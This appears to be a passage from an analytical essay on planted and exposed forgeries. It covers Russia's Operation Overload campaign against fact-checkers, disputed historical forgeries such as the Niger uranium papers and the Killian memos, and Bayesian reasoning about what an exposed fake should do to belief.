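Its connection to the Russian state is clearer. The defence and foreign ministries shared 29 of its stories on Telegram between March and July 2022, by Romero's count. DW's *Fact check* (2025) reports that the European Union sanctioned an organisation called ANO Dialog in 2023, partly for running War on Fakes. ANO Dialog later founded the Global Fact-Checking Network with TASS, the Russian state news agency. The network's name differs by one word from that of the International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies independent fact-checkers.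 The Russian network was still active in November 2026, when it complained that Google had blocked its account and given sanctions as the reason. Mironov (2026), in *Международные фактчекеры объявили, что Google незаконно заблокировал их аккаунт* ("International fact-checkers say Google illegally blocked their account"), reported the complaint for the Russian state broadcaster's news site. The network says it is not under sanctions itself.

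### Operation Overload

Suppose the manager of the paint works invents a story that the residents' leader takes bribes. He poses as a worried citizen, emails the story to the town newspaper and asks whether it is true. The paper investigates and prints the headline "No evidence that residents' leader took bribes". The manager is satisfied because the whole town has now heard the accusation and a reporter has spent a week on it instead of on the river.

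A pro-Russian campaign has been sending fakes to fact-checkers since at least August 2023. The news agency AFP and Antibot4Navalny, a group that tracks pro-Russian bots, described part of it in January 2024 under the name Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting dolls. *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Finnish software company CheckFirst and the research organisation Reset Tech, gave the campaign the name most later reports use.

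The operators first post a fake on Russian-language Telegram channels, such as a video with a Western broadcaster's logo or a photograph of graffiti that nobody painted. Kremlin-aligned websites then publish it, and fake accounts on X post it in replies to news organisations. Finally, the operators email fact-checkers links to these posts with a request such as "Please check". By then the fake seems to have spread widely online, although the same people posted most of the copies.

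Atanasova and colleagues found that the operators had contacted more than 800 organisations through X. They also collected 221 emails from 20 organisations, many of which had received identical messages. To measure the effect, they searched for coverage of about 50 of the fakes and found 250 articles, about five per fake, by fact-checkers and by news outlets reporting on the debunks.

The email campaign turned out to be much larger. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024), an update from that September, put the total at around 71,000 emails to nearly 250 organisations since January. It also linked the campaign to Russia through a Russian home internet address used to send the emails.

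By 2025 the operators were using AI to fake the voices of journalists and public figures. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, which announced a third report that year, counted over 700 emails and nearly 600 separate fakes since September 2024, compared with about 250 fakes in the first report. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients over the same period. Both email counts could be right if the first covers distinct emails and the second covers every copy sent, since sending 700 emails to 240 recipients would make 168,000 copies. The operators apparently did not use AI to write the emails.

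### What the operators want

The sender of one email came close to stating the aim. After a journalist at CORRECTIV, a German newsroom, replied in February 2024 with an assessment of the claims, the sender thanked CORRECTIV and asked whether its work could be "seen by as many people as possible". Atanasova and colleagues treat this as proof that the operators want publicity even for a debunk, but a citizen worried about disinformation might ask the same thing. The identical emails and shared Telegram channels are better evidence that the senders were not worried citizens, and people who send their own fakes to fact-checkers can't be very afraid of a debunk.

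The senders could want the publicity a debunk brings, or they could simply want to waste the fact-checkers' time. *Operation Overload Impersonates Media to Influence 2024 US Election* (2024), by the research team at the security company Recorded Future, concludes that they want both. It rates the aim of wasting time as almost certain, and the hope that the media will carry the claims to a wider audience as very likely. A fact-checker who investigates a fake loses that time even if they publish nothing.

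In either case, the operators want something different from what the makers of the 2022 videos wanted. Those videos work only if viewers accept that the supposed Ukrainian clip is fake, because seeing it exposed makes them doubt real footage. The emailed fakes carry messages that the operators want people to believe, such as that Ukrainian refugees are criminals or that a Western politician is corrupt. The operators would presumably prefer a newspaper to report one as true, but a headline calling it fake is an acceptable second best. So these fakes are not plants, even though their makers tolerate exposure and sometimes ask for it.

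### Whether it still works

Fact-checkers seem to have learned to ignore the emails, at least in south-eastern Europe. SEECheck's *Operation Overload in SEE* draws on interviews with staff at fact-checking organisations in Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia. Jordi Ilić of the Croatian site Faktograf said that the first few emails looked like real enquiries, until suspicious attachments and links to Telegram groups began to appear. Vesna Radojević of Raskrikavanje, in Serbia, described the emails as "a pretty stereotypical bot job", full of words like "scandal" and "shock". Fact-checkers warned each other and began deleting the emails as spam.

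This is testimony from a few newsrooms, not a count of articles like the one from 2024. But it is consistent with Recorded Future's assessment that the operation's attempts to disrupt the French elections and the Paris Olympics in summer 2024 had not attracted significant attention from the mainstream media or on social media.

The researchers who track the campaign sound more alarmed. When EU DisinfoLab hosted them for a webinar in September 2025, it announced that the operation was "going stronger than ever" and had hit record numbers on all metrics. But the metrics it listed, such as the amount of content and the number of targets, measure the operators' effort rather than its effect. The 71,000 emails of 2024 were spread across 250 organisations, so each received only one or two per working day on average. Investigating every email would be a real burden, but the burden is trivial if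 staff recognise the sender's style.

In September 2026, the operation turned to the American midterm elections. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 videos with the CNN logo in which celebrities appear to call Democrats criminals and urge people not to vote for them. Lautman's *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the makers used real footage of the celebrities and altered the sound.

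Stolen logos have become very common. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 906 such fakes published between March 2023 and September 2026, according to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026). Of these, 82 impersonated the broadcaster Euronews. The count combines three Kremlin-linked campaigns, so it shows how popular the method is, not how well any one campaign is doing. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* puts the increase over the last year at 850 per cent.

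### Whether to publish a debunk

A fact-checker who recognises one of these fakes still has to decide whether to write about it. A debunk exposes the claim to readers who might never have seen it, and people tend to find a statement more believable after seeing it several times. The operators can also exploit a careful verdict, for example by quoting "partially true" as an endorsement. But if the fact-checker stays silent and the fake spreads anyway, people who look it up will find only the fake.

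The harm from publishing is partly conjecture. Atanasova and colleagues counted the articles about the fakes, but that count doesn't measure what readers believed afterwards. Many readers presumably learned that the video was false. The wasted effort is easier to establish, since some stories attracted dozens of nearly identical debunks from different organisations. One good debunk that the others linked to would have saved most of that work.

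A sensible rule is to publish a debunk only when the fake has already reached a substantial audience, but Operation Overload makes its fakes look as if they have. A video that appears on ten Telegram channels, three websites and a hundred X accounts may have reached hardly anyone if the operators control all of them. Before publishing, the fact-checker has to look for people outside the network who have shared the fake, because large view counts on the network's own posts are not enough.

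CheckFirst advises journalists to explain the campaign behind a fake rather than report on the fake in isolation. This seems right to me in most cases where the evidence connects the fake to the campaign.

An article about the campaign can cover many fakes at once and give each false claim a sentence instead of a headline. It also teaches readers how the operators work, which will help them with later fakes too. But publicity has not stopped the operators. CheckFirst found them still very active three months after its first report.

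The advice also depends on identifying the campaign correctly. Atanasova and colleagues list warning signs such as a Gmail address made of a name and a number, or a request to verify a sensational story about Ukraine, but many honest readers have such addresses and send such requests. The operators also impersonate real people. *Operation Overload* (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2026) describes accounts on the social network Bluesky in the names of political candidates, university staff and others who had not yet joined.

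Links to Telegram channels the campaign has used before are much stronger evidence, especially when other newsrooms have received the same email. Without such evidence, a fact-checker who blames the Kremlin for a stray rumour may be accusing a confused reader of working for Russia.

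## Inferring motive when nobody has confessed

Doubled file names and shared Telegram channels can connect a fake to its makers, but most disputed fakes leave no such trace. People then tend to reason backwards from the result, concluding that because the exposure hurt one side, the other side must have planted the fake. At least five well-known forgeries have attracted this suspicion, and nobody has proved it for any of them.

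### The Indonesian forgeries

In 1961, Richard Helms of the CIA showed the Senate a set of forgeries. The four about Indonesia were crude, but they were right that the United States had supported the rebels against President Sukarno. Cambridge Clarion raises the possibility that they were planted. In the passage it reprints, Victor Marchetti and John Marks argue only that Helms knew the forgeries' message was accurate.

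The rival explanation is that the Soviet bloc forged the papers and wanted people to believe them. The CIA's *Psywar By Forgery* ties 32 cases from 1957 to mid-1959 to the bloc's propaganda aims, and sorts 25 of them into nine connected series. The CIA was not a neutral judge, but the variety of Helms's collection also counts against an American plant. It included a fake secret agreement on the use of Japanese troops anywhere in Asia, which an American who wanted to discredit the Indonesian story had no need to forge. A communist propagandist also didn't need inside knowledge to get Indonesia right, because in May 1958 Indonesian forces had shot down Allen Pope, an American who was flying bombing missions for the rebels.

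The CIA has produced false political literature. In *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, Marchetti and Marks describe balloons that the agency launched from Taiwan in 1967, carrying leaflets in the names of invented Chinese opposition groups. The planners calculated that if the Chinese saw through the leaflets, they would blame Taiwan. The agency had prepared for exposure but still wanted readers to believe the leaflets. The leaflets are therefore poor evidence that it forged the Indonesian papers in order to have them exposed.

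### The Niger uranium papers

In October 2002 Rocco Martino, a former informant for Italian intelligence who sold information, offered a journalist papers that appeared to show Niger agreeing to supply Iraq with uranium. Her magazine did not publish them, but she gave copies to the American embassy in Rome. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that the papers were not authentic. One letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years before its date.

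That October, Seymour Hersh reported in *The New Yorker* a former senior CIA officer's claim that a group of retired colleagues had forged the papers in the late summer of 2002. The officer said they were angry with Vice-President Dick Cheney and other officials, who they believed accepted raw intelligence without checking it, and wanted those officials to be humiliated by falling for an obvious fake. If this is true, the papers meet all three conditions for a plant. But Hersh relied on one unnamed source, and he wrote that the intelligence community had nothing like a consensus on who forged the papers.

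The dates are a serious problem for the theory. According to the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report, a foreign intelligence service (others have identified it as Italy's) began telling Washington about the uranium deal in October 2001. In February 2002 the CIA circulated what it described as the verbatim text of the agreement. So some form of the supposed agreement existed at least six months before the retired officers are said to have written it. The officers could have forged papers to match a report they had heard about, but then somebody else invented the deal, and the theory no longer explains where the story came from.

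Profit is the main rival explanation. Martino wanted money for the papers, and in 2005 the FBI reportedly concluded that they were forged for financial gain, not to influence American policy. The FBI reopened the investigation later that year.

### The Killian memos

On 8 September 2004, two months before the presidential election, CBS News broadcast memos that Jerry Killian appeared to have typed in 1972 and 1973. Killian, who died in 1984, had been George W. Bush's squadron commander in the Texas Air National Guard. In the memos he complained that Bush had disobeyed an order to take a medical exam and that a superior wanted a kinder evaluation of him. Critics noticed that the typeface and spacing matched Microsoft Word. Within two weeks CBS admitted that it could not authenticate the memos, and the scandal over its reporting largely replaced the story about Bush's service.

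Some Democrats suspected that this was the intention. Terry McAuliffe, the party's chairman, suggested that reporters question Karl Rove, Bush's chief strategist. Maurice Hinchey, a congressman from New York, said in February 2005 that he believed Rove was behind the memos, but conceded that he had no proof. No evidence has since connected Rove to them. CBS gave the White House copies before the broadcast, and nobody there disputed them. That could mean officials knew the memos were fake and kept quiet, but officials seeing them for the first time would also have found it hard to dispute them in a few hours.

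The memos can be traced back only to Bill Burkett, a retired Guard officer and critic of Bush, who gave them to CBS. He first named a fellow guardsman as his source, then admitted that he had lied. He now said that a woman calling herself Lucy Ramirez had arranged the handover, and that he had burned the papers after copying them. Burkett denied forging anything. If his second account is true, the woman could have been working for anyone, including Bush's side. If it is false, the forger was more likely someone who disliked Bush and hoped the memos would pass as genuine.

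Killian's former secretary, Marian Carr Knox, said that she had not typed the memos and thought they were fake, but that they reflected what Killian had felt. Somebody may therefore have tried to reconstruct documents that once existed. An independent panel that CBS appointed could not even establish with certainty that the memos were forgeries.

### The Schumer complaint

In December 2017 several news organisations received a password-protected PDF that looked like a 2012 sexual harassment lawsuit against Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. It named a real former member of his staff. Snopes reports that the document listed no lawyers and that some of the alleged incidents fell on dates when Schumer was travelling. The newsrooms turned it down. Chuck Johnson and Mike Cernovich, two far-right internet personalities, boasted that they were about to end a senator's career.

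Schumer gave the document to the Capitol Police and asked for criminal charges. Johnson and Cernovich then said a hoaxer had supplied it, and Johnson offered $10,000 for the names of those responsible.

Snopes treats the incident as part of a trend in which political operatives plant false stories to discredit reporters, and compares it with the false accusation against Roy Moore a few weeks earlier. The comparison is weak because the Washington Post traced that accuser to the offices of Project Veritas, while Snopes doesn't identify a forger here. Someone who only wanted to ruin Schumer would have sent the same file to the same newsrooms. The forger might also have wanted to embarrass Johnson and Cernovich. Cernovich was a promising target because he had recently given BuzzFeed News settlement papers about another Democrat, John Conyers, that led to Conyers's resignation.

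People who pass on a bad forgery have their own reason to prefer the idea that it was a hoax, because they look less careless if a skilled enemy made it to fool them. Johnson called the complaint "very sophisticated", although its flaws were basic, and Cernovich called himself a victim, or almost one.

### The Epstein–Nassar letter

Early on 23 December 2025, the US Justice Department released about 30,000 pages from its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They included a handwritten letter signed "J. Epstein" to Larry Nassar, the former gymnastics doctor imprisoned for sexual abuse. The writer announced his own death and claimed that "our president" shared their love of young girls. Donald Trump was president on the letter's supposed date. According to *DoJ DENIES Epstein Letter To Larry Nassar Mentioning 'Our President' Is Real* (Malashenko, 2025), the Department posted at 1.30 that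 afternoon that it was looking into the letter, and at 3.27 that the FBI had confirmed it was fake.

Some people had already believed the letter. AlterNet's *Trump 'love for young girls' suicide letter considered a fake* carries a correction because AlterNet first treated the letter as real.

The Department gave three reasons. The handwriting did not appear to match Epstein's, the return address lacked the jail's name and his inmate number, and the letter was postmarked in Northern Virginia three days after he died in New York. The date alone would be weak evidence, because jail staff can delay outgoing mail, but a delay would not explain a postmark from another state.

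In July 2020, the FBI asked its laboratory to compare the handwriting. Axios' *Epstein letter to Larry Nassar is fake, Justice Department says* (2025) reported that it was unclear whether the announcement was based on that request, and Malashenko could not immediately find the laboratory's conclusion. When FOX 2 Detroit asked the FBI about this, a spokesperson referred the station back to the Justice Department (*Unanswered questions as DOJ refutes letter to child predator Larry Nassar*, 2025). The letter is very probably a forgery, but "confirmed" was a strong word for the evidence the Department published.

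MEAWW's *DOJ slammed for trying to discredit Epstein’s 2019 letter* (2025) quotes a post by Mike Nellis, a Democratic strategist, alleging that the Justice Department knowingly released a fake to give Trump's defenders an answer to everything else in the files. This would not strictly be a plant, since Nellis did not accuse officials of making the letter, but they would have been using somebody else's forgery as one.

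The letter's history rules out the stronger theory that officials forged it for the 2025 release. The FBI's laboratory request records that the letter was addressed to an Arizona prison where Nassar no longer lived, and that it was returned to Epstein's jail as undeliverable. A jail officer told the FBI about it on 25 September 2019. Sisak and Balsamo (2023), in *New details about Jeffrey Epstein’s jail suicide*, reported it as Epstein's own two years before the release. They had not seen the letter and relied on an email in which a jail investigator wrote, "It appeared he mailed it out and it was returned back to him". Whoever posted the letter in August 2019 could not have foreseen that Congress would order the files published six years later.

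The remaining accusation, that the Department released the letter knowing it was fake, is harder to test. The law required the Department to publish all its unclassified records on Epstein. *With few Epstein files released, conspiracy theories flourish and questions remain* (Fowler, 2026) lists exemptions for such things as victims' identities and active investigations, but none for forgeries. Officials would therefore have had to release the letter whether or not they knew it was fake.

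Those who knew it was fake could have labelled it, so the lack of a label is some evidence for Nellis's view. But the Department was already late and under heavy criticism, and it was releasing unvetted tips from the public. Narativ's *Two Fakes in Four Days* describes another fake in the files, a computer animation of Epstein's death that somebody had emailed to the FBI in 2021, asking whether it was real. The Deputy Attorney General, Todd Blanche, explained that the Department sometimes releases fakes "because they simply are in our possession". *Two Fakes in Four Days* argues that readers will now doubt the genuine files too, whether the cause was incompetence or strategy. If so, that doubt can't be used to infer which it was.

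### The argument from benefit

People who suspect a plant usually rely on some version of the question "Who benefits?" Applied to the forged laboratory report about the paint works, the full argument is:

1. The exposure of the report harmed the residents.
2. The manager of the works benefited from that harm.
3. Whoever forged the report foresaw the harm and wanted it.
4. Only the manager had a reason to want it.
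5. Therefore the manager forged the report, or had somebody forge it.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Many people confirm only that the residents suffered and the manager benefited, which is usually easy to do. Those facts do not settle the disputed question of whether the forger wanted the harm.

A forger may not have foreseen the harm. A resident who copied an old letterhead would have expected the report to hold up. Other forgers foresee exposure and go ahead anyway. In *Soviet Active Measures: Focus on Forgeries*, the US Department of State explains that Soviet forgers knew the supposed author of a document would promptly deny it, but calculated that a denial would never entirely undo the damage. They would still have preferred to avoid exposure.

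Several parties also usually benefit from an exposure. The exposure of the Niger papers helped opponents of the war, the Iraqi government, CIA officers who had doubted the story and the governments that had refused to join the invasion, and they can't all have forged the papers. The exposure of the fake complaint against Schumer embarrassed two of his enemies and made the next accusation against him easier to dismiss, so inferring guilt from benefit would make Schumer himself a suspect, though he took the document to the police.

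A debunked forgery can benefit someone decades later. In 2006 the State Department criticised Daniele Ganser's book on secret armies in Western Europe for citing a forged US Army manual, which congressional hearings had exposed as a fabrication in 1980. Cambridge Clarion lists this among the possible uses of planted forgeries. But the Department attributes the manual to the Soviets, and American officials could use the forgery against Ganser no matter who had made it. Likewise, even if a resident had typed the report, the manager of the paint works would be glad to announce that the laboratory had closed.

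People other than the cause's enemies also have reasons to forge. Supporters forge because they are sure the claim is true but lack proof. Profiteers forge for money, which Martino hoped to get. Attention-seekers may not care what happens to the cause, and an unknown person who mailed a prison a dead man's confession could easily be one of them.

### How often enemies are the forgers

The argument would be stronger if most exposed forgeries came from the cause's opponents, but nobody seems to have counted, across a large set of exposed fakes, how many came from supporters, profiteers, attention-seekers and opponents. Such a count would be difficult because the origin of many fakes never becomes known.

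The nearest evidence concerns false flags. McCarthy and Jacobson (2022), in *False flags*, asked historians and political scientists how common false flags are. The experts agreed that governments have carried them out, as Germany did in 1939 when it staged a Polish raid on a German radio station, but said secrecy makes the frequency hard to know. McCarthy and Jacobson conclude that baseless allegations of false flags have outnumbered actual false flags in recent years. That is a reason for caution about alleged plants too, but it is a journalistic judgement about staged attacks, not a count of forged documents.

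The probability that an exposed forgery is a plant depends heavily on what share of forgeries opponents make, and that share is unknown. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that opponents make 5 of every 100 forgeries that support local campaigns. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the opponents' forgeries are exposed, because their makers want them to be, but only 30 per cent of the others are. Then 4.5 of the opponents' forgeries and 28.5 of the others will be exposed, so about one exposed forgery in seven is a plant. If opponents make only 1 forgery in 100, the proportion of plants among exposed forgeries falls to about 3 per cent. If they make 20, it rises to 43 per cent.

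Learning that the opponents benefited hardly changes any of these figures, because opponents benefit from almost every exposed forgery, whoever made it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

### A model of vigilance

A speaker's motives affect how far a listener should trust a statement. Psychologists use *vigilance* to mean the habit of adjusting trust to a speaker's competence and motives. In *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) worked out how an ideal listener would adjust for motives when a speaker recommends something.

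Let L(a) be what the listener gains from taking an action a, and S(a) what the speaker gains if she takes it. The speaker's benevolence is a number λ between 0 (purely selfish) and 1 (purely altruistic). What he is really trying to achieve is then a weighted mixture of the two gains:

J(a) = λL(a) + (1 − λ)S(a)

He chooses his statement u for its effect on a trusting listener, who takes action a with probability π(a | u) after hearing it:

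P(u | S, L, λ) ∝ exp[β Σₐ J(a) π(a | u)]

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably he picks the statement that serves his aims best. The vigilant listener knows that he chooses in this way and reasons back from what he said to what the action is worth to her:

P(L | u) ∝ P(u | S, L, λ) P(S) P(L) P(λ)

The last three terms are her prior beliefs about his gains, her own gains and his benevolence. If she is unsure of his gains or his benevolence, she averages over the possibilities.

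Suppose a plumber in the river town tells a resident to buy filter A rather than filter B. Exactly one filter removes the solvent, and before his advice she thinks each is equally likely to be the one that works. The working filter is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. The plumber earns a commission on A, also worth 1, and nothing on B. His benevolence is one half, β is 4, and a trusting customer would buy whichever filter he names.

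If A works, selling A serves both the customer and the salesman, so J(A) = 1 and J(B) = 0, and the formula gives him a 98 per cent chance of recommending A. If B works, her interest favours B as much as his commission favours A, so J(A) and J(B) are both one half and he recommends A 50 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio of his advice is therefore 98/50, or about 2, and her probability that A works rises from 50 to 66 per cent.

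Without the commission, the same plumber would recommend A 88 per cent of the time if it worked and 12 per cent of the time if it did not, so his advice would raise her confidence that A works to 88 per cent. With the commission and no benevolence at all, he recommends A equally often in both cases, and her confidence stays at 50 per cent. Oktar and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with three actions, in which the listener completely ignored a purely selfish speaker but did not conclude that he was wrong. In these cases a motive to mislead makes a statement worthless as evidence, but does not make it evidence for the opposite.

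People judge advice much as the model predicts. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* describes an experiment in which 626 American adults judged recommendations of credit cards, houses and medicines. Participants trusted advisers less as the reward for a successful recommendation grew, but the reward mattered less when the adviser seemed to care about them. Their average answers correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or higher in all three settings.

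A cruder rule, benevolence minus reward, fitted the individual answers slightly better than the model did. But it failed to predict the result of a second experiment, with 555 adults, in which adviser and participant stood to gain together, for example by splitting a referral bonus. A larger reward made these participants trust the advice more, as the model predicts.

Participants knew who was advising them and what the adviser stood to gain, but someone who plants a fabrication hides both. If the resident thinks there is an even chance that the plumber gets a commission, her probability for filter A is 75 per cent, between the answers for a plumber with a commission and one without. That figure depends on her guess about the commission. Judging an anonymous forgery requires a similar guess about how often enemies pose as friends, and nobody has measured that base rate.

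The residents who received the forged laboratory report were also wrong about who was speaking to them. They judged the motives of a laboratory with no stake in the dispute, or of an anonymous well-wisher who seemed to share their aims. The manager's interests were opposed to theirs, because he gained from whatever discredited them. The model can represent opposed interests, but the listener has to know they are opposed before she can apply it that way. It therefore helps her discount what a known salesman says, but offers little help in finding out that the well-wisher works for the paint company.

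### Evidence that separates the explanations

To identify an origin, an investigator needs observations that are much more probable under one explanation than under the others. Four kinds have done most of the work in real cases:

- *Custody.* A record of who held the item, and when, can eliminate whole theories. The jail's records from 2019 show that nobody forged the Nassar letter for the 2025 release, and the reports of the Niger deal from 2001 and 2002 count heavily against Hersh's source. A gap in custody, like the one behind Burkett, leaves most theories standing.
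- *Money.* A payment from the paint works to the person who typed the laboratory report would be hard to explain unless the works commissioned it. An attempt to sell the report to the residents would point towards profit.
- *Communications.* Messages in which people plan the exposure before the fake has spread are close to a confession. James O'Keefe's appeal to donors about an "embedded" operative was useful for this reason, although he wrote it afterwards.
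- *Prior access to proof of falsity.* If the manager obtained the record of the laboratory's closure a week before the residents received the report, he has something to explain. The access has to belong to the people who released the fake. The Justice Department had held the FBI's doubts about the Nassar letter on file since 2020, but it also held more than a million other documents, and nobody has shown that the officials who released the letter had read the request.

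These observations can also clear a suspect. If the manager's first request for the closure record came two days after the newspaper printed the report, he probably learned of the forgery like everyone else.

Crudeness, convenience for the other side and an accurate message are weak evidence of a plant, even though they can feel persuasive. Careless supporters and hurried profiteers also produce crude work, nearly every exposed fake is convenient for the other side, and supporters also forge evidence for things they have good reason to believe. The Indonesian papers were crude, convenient for Washington and accurate in their message, but each of these features has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so together they barely change the odds of a plant.

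## What an exposed fake should do to belief, and what it does

Investigators often cannot find out who made a fake, so readers have to judge the underlying claim without knowing whether a supporter or an opponent forged the evidence. As with the laboratory report, readers should by default be as confident in the claim as they were before the fake appeared, and they need a separate reason to become less confident than that. It is often reasonable to do so because the forger may also have supplied some of the other evidence, or because people with real evidence might not have needed to forge any.

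### Returning to where belief stood

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, defended the rule in *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (2007). He argued that faulty reasoning does not reliably produce false conclusions, so negating a bad argument's conclusion is not a way to find the truth. For example, many embarrassing people believe in flying saucers, but this is evidence against alien visitors only if such believers would be rarer in a world that aliens really visited. Likewise, a forged laboratory report is evidence against a factory leak only if such forgeries would be rarer when the factory really was leaking.

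A reader can still learn from bad evidence how much to trust the next piece. If she learns that nearly every dispute about a polluted river produces a forged laboratory report, she should give the next anonymous report less weight than she gave the first. But this only brings the new report's likelihood ratio closer to 1, so she has no reason to believe the claim less than she did before the report arrived.

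### When the same people supplied other evidence

Suppose the residents' group had also posted a photograph of dead fish below the works. The reader thinks an honest group would have a 60 per cent chance of finding such a scene if the works is leaking and 10 per cent if it is not. A dishonest group would stage the scene if necessary, so it would have a 60 per cent chance of posting the photograph in either case.

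At first she is 90 per cent sure that the group is honest. The photograph has a 60 per cent chance of appearing if there is a leak and a 15 per cent chance if there is none, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Her prior odds of a leak were 1 to 4, and the photograph raises them to even. After the forgery comes to light, she thinks the group is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. The chance of the photograph appearing without a leak rises to 35 per cent, the ratio falls to about 1.7, and her belief in the leak drops to 30 per cent.

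She was right to drop below 50 per cent, because the forgery also weakened the photograph as evidence. But even if she decided that the group was completely dishonest, the photograph's ratio would only fall to 1, which would return her to the 20 per cent she started with.

The group didn't write the report, but it failed to check a document from a stranger. That is a reason to doubt other documents that strangers send it, but a much weaker reason to doubt a photograph that one of its members took. It is no reason to doubt the readings from a real laboratory, which the town council wrongly discounted because the same people had presented them.

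### How the news of the fake arrived

In another essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky imagines a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky points out that the listener can't tell what to conclude until she knows how the speaker chose which flips to report.

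If he chose those three flips before tossing the coin, each head favours the heads-biased coin by 2 to 1, and together they favour it by 8 to 1. If he instead reports every head he sees, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the same announcement favours the tails-biased coin by 16 to 1.

People also choose which fakes to publicise. A newspaper might examine forty documents about the paint works and print a story only about the forged one. A reader who knows this also knows that the other thirty-nine passed inspection, which matters much more than the one that failed. If the manager of the works pointed the newspaper to the forgery, the reader has mostly learned that he knew which document to check.

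The same essay describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. A commenter, Kingreaper, pointed out that the arguer might give absurd reasons for choosing box A, such as the turquoise elephants on its lid, because the owner of box B was paying him. A planted fake works the same way, but with false evidence instead of bad arguments. Kingreaper concluded that a listener should never lower her estimate because of the arguer's behaviour unless she has outside evidence about which side he is on.

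That is slightly too strict. A listener who doesn't know who hired this arguer may still know that most people who argue for box A work for its owner. In that case a weak argument should lower her estimate a little, by an amount that depends on how often the owner of box B plays the trick. The economist Robin Hanson commented on the essay that we really want to know which filters people typically apply in each area of life.

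Yudkowsky also warns against using the filter as an excuse to ignore any unwelcome argument. A resident who dismisses every correction as the manager's propaganda makes this mistake. The laboratory had in fact closed, even though the manager had a motive for revealing it.

### Would people with real evidence forge it?

The other reason to lower belief is that forging is risky, so if the residents had a genuine reading that showed solvent in the river, they would presumably publish it instead of typing a false one. A forgery by a supporter therefore suggests that the supporters lack good evidence, which is more likely if the claim is false.

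The strength of this inference depends on how easily supporters could get real evidence if the claim were true. Residents can sample a river with a bottle, so their failure to produce a real reading is informative. But if the leak runs through a drain inside the factory, they might have no proof even though they are right. A police officer who invents evidence against a guilty suspect is in a similar position, as is whoever forged the Killian memos, if Killian's secretary was right that the memos were fake but their content was accurate. In such cases, a supporter may be almost equally likely to forge evidence whether the claim is true or false.

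The inference also assumes that a supporter made the fake. A manager who plants a forged report leads the town to think the residents would have used better evidence if they had any, even though the residents never chose to forge anything.

### A worked example

The following invented figures give the probability that a fake supporting a claim is exposed during a dispute over it, for each of three possible origins of the fake. To keep the sums simple, at most one such fake is exposed. A reader starts at even odds that the claim is true.

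| Who made the exposed fake | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Reader's belief in the claim after the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 2% | 4% | 33% |
| Opponents (a plant) | 1% | 0.2% | 83% |
| Unrelated hoaxers | 3% | 3% | 50% |
| Unknown | 6% | 7.2% | 45% |

Supporters forge twice as often when the claim is false, because they then have less real evidence. Proof that a supporter made the fake therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2/4 and lowers the reader's belief from 50 to 33 per cent. Opponents plant fakes five times as often when the claim is true, assuming that a manager who knows his works is leaking has more need to discredit the accusation than one who can invite inspectors in. Proof that an opponent planted the fake therefore has a ratio of 5 and raises her belief to 83 per cent. If the fake came from a hoaxer who doesn't care about the river, her belief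 stays at 50 per cent.

If she doesn't know the fake's origin, she adds up each column. An exposed fake has a 6 per cent chance of appearing if the claim is true and 7.2 per cent if it is false. The ratio is about 0.83, so her belief falls to 45 per cent.

The fall is small because supporters probably didn't make the fake either. At even odds, the average probability of an exposed fake is 3 per cent from supporters, 3 per cent from hoaxers and 0.6 per cent from opponents. This fake therefore has about a 9 per cent chance (0.6 out of 6.6) of being a plant by opponents, and about a 45 per cent chance each of coming from supporters or hoaxers.

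The figures suggest that a fake of unknown origin is weak evidence against the claim it appears to support, and that it probably wasn't planted to discredit that claim, though partisans rarely accept both conclusions.

Modest evidence about who made the fake can change the reader's conclusion. Suppose she finds a clue that is ten times as probable if opponents made the fake as if anybody else did. The chance of a plant rises from 9 to 50 per cent, and her belief in the claim rises to about 63 per cent. A ratio of only 2.5 would return her to even odds.

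The clue, however, has to come from something other than her opinion of the claim. A reader who starts 80 per cent sure of the leak will calculate a 13 per cent chance that the fake is a plant, while a reader who starts at 20 per cent will calculate 5 per cent. Both are reasoning correctly, which may be one reason supporters of a cause are so quick to suspect a plant. But the believer can't then count her suspicion as a new reason to believe in the leak, because it came from that belief.

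### Changing the assumptions

The most doubtful input is the 0.2 per cent for opponents of a false claim. It is based on the assumption that people rarely plant fakes to discredit a claim they think is false, but James Randi, who planted two fake psychics in a laboratory, thought that psychic powers were not real. Opponents like him may feel that they are exposing gullibility. Others, such as the manager of a clean factory, might forge the report because they are tired of an accusation they can't disprove.

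Suppose the table also included opponents with no inside knowledge, who would plant a fake with a probability of 0.6 per cent whether the claim is true or false. The total for opponents is then 1.6 per cent if the claim is true and 0.8 per cent if it is false. Proof of a plant has a ratio of 2 instead of 5, and belief rises to 67 per cent instead of 83. If all the opponents were guessing, a plant would be no evidence about the claim, just as Randi's hoax gave no evidence about whether minds can bend metal.

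The 83 per cent therefore applies only when the person who planted the fake was in a position to know the truth. The residents can reasonably ask why the manager of the works would frame them if he had nothing to hide. They should be more careful if the culprit is a stranger who dislikes environmentalists. *Seq Rerun Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, which introduces Yudkowsky's essay for a later discussion, mocks bloggers who think they must be doing something right because their enemies make idiotic comments.

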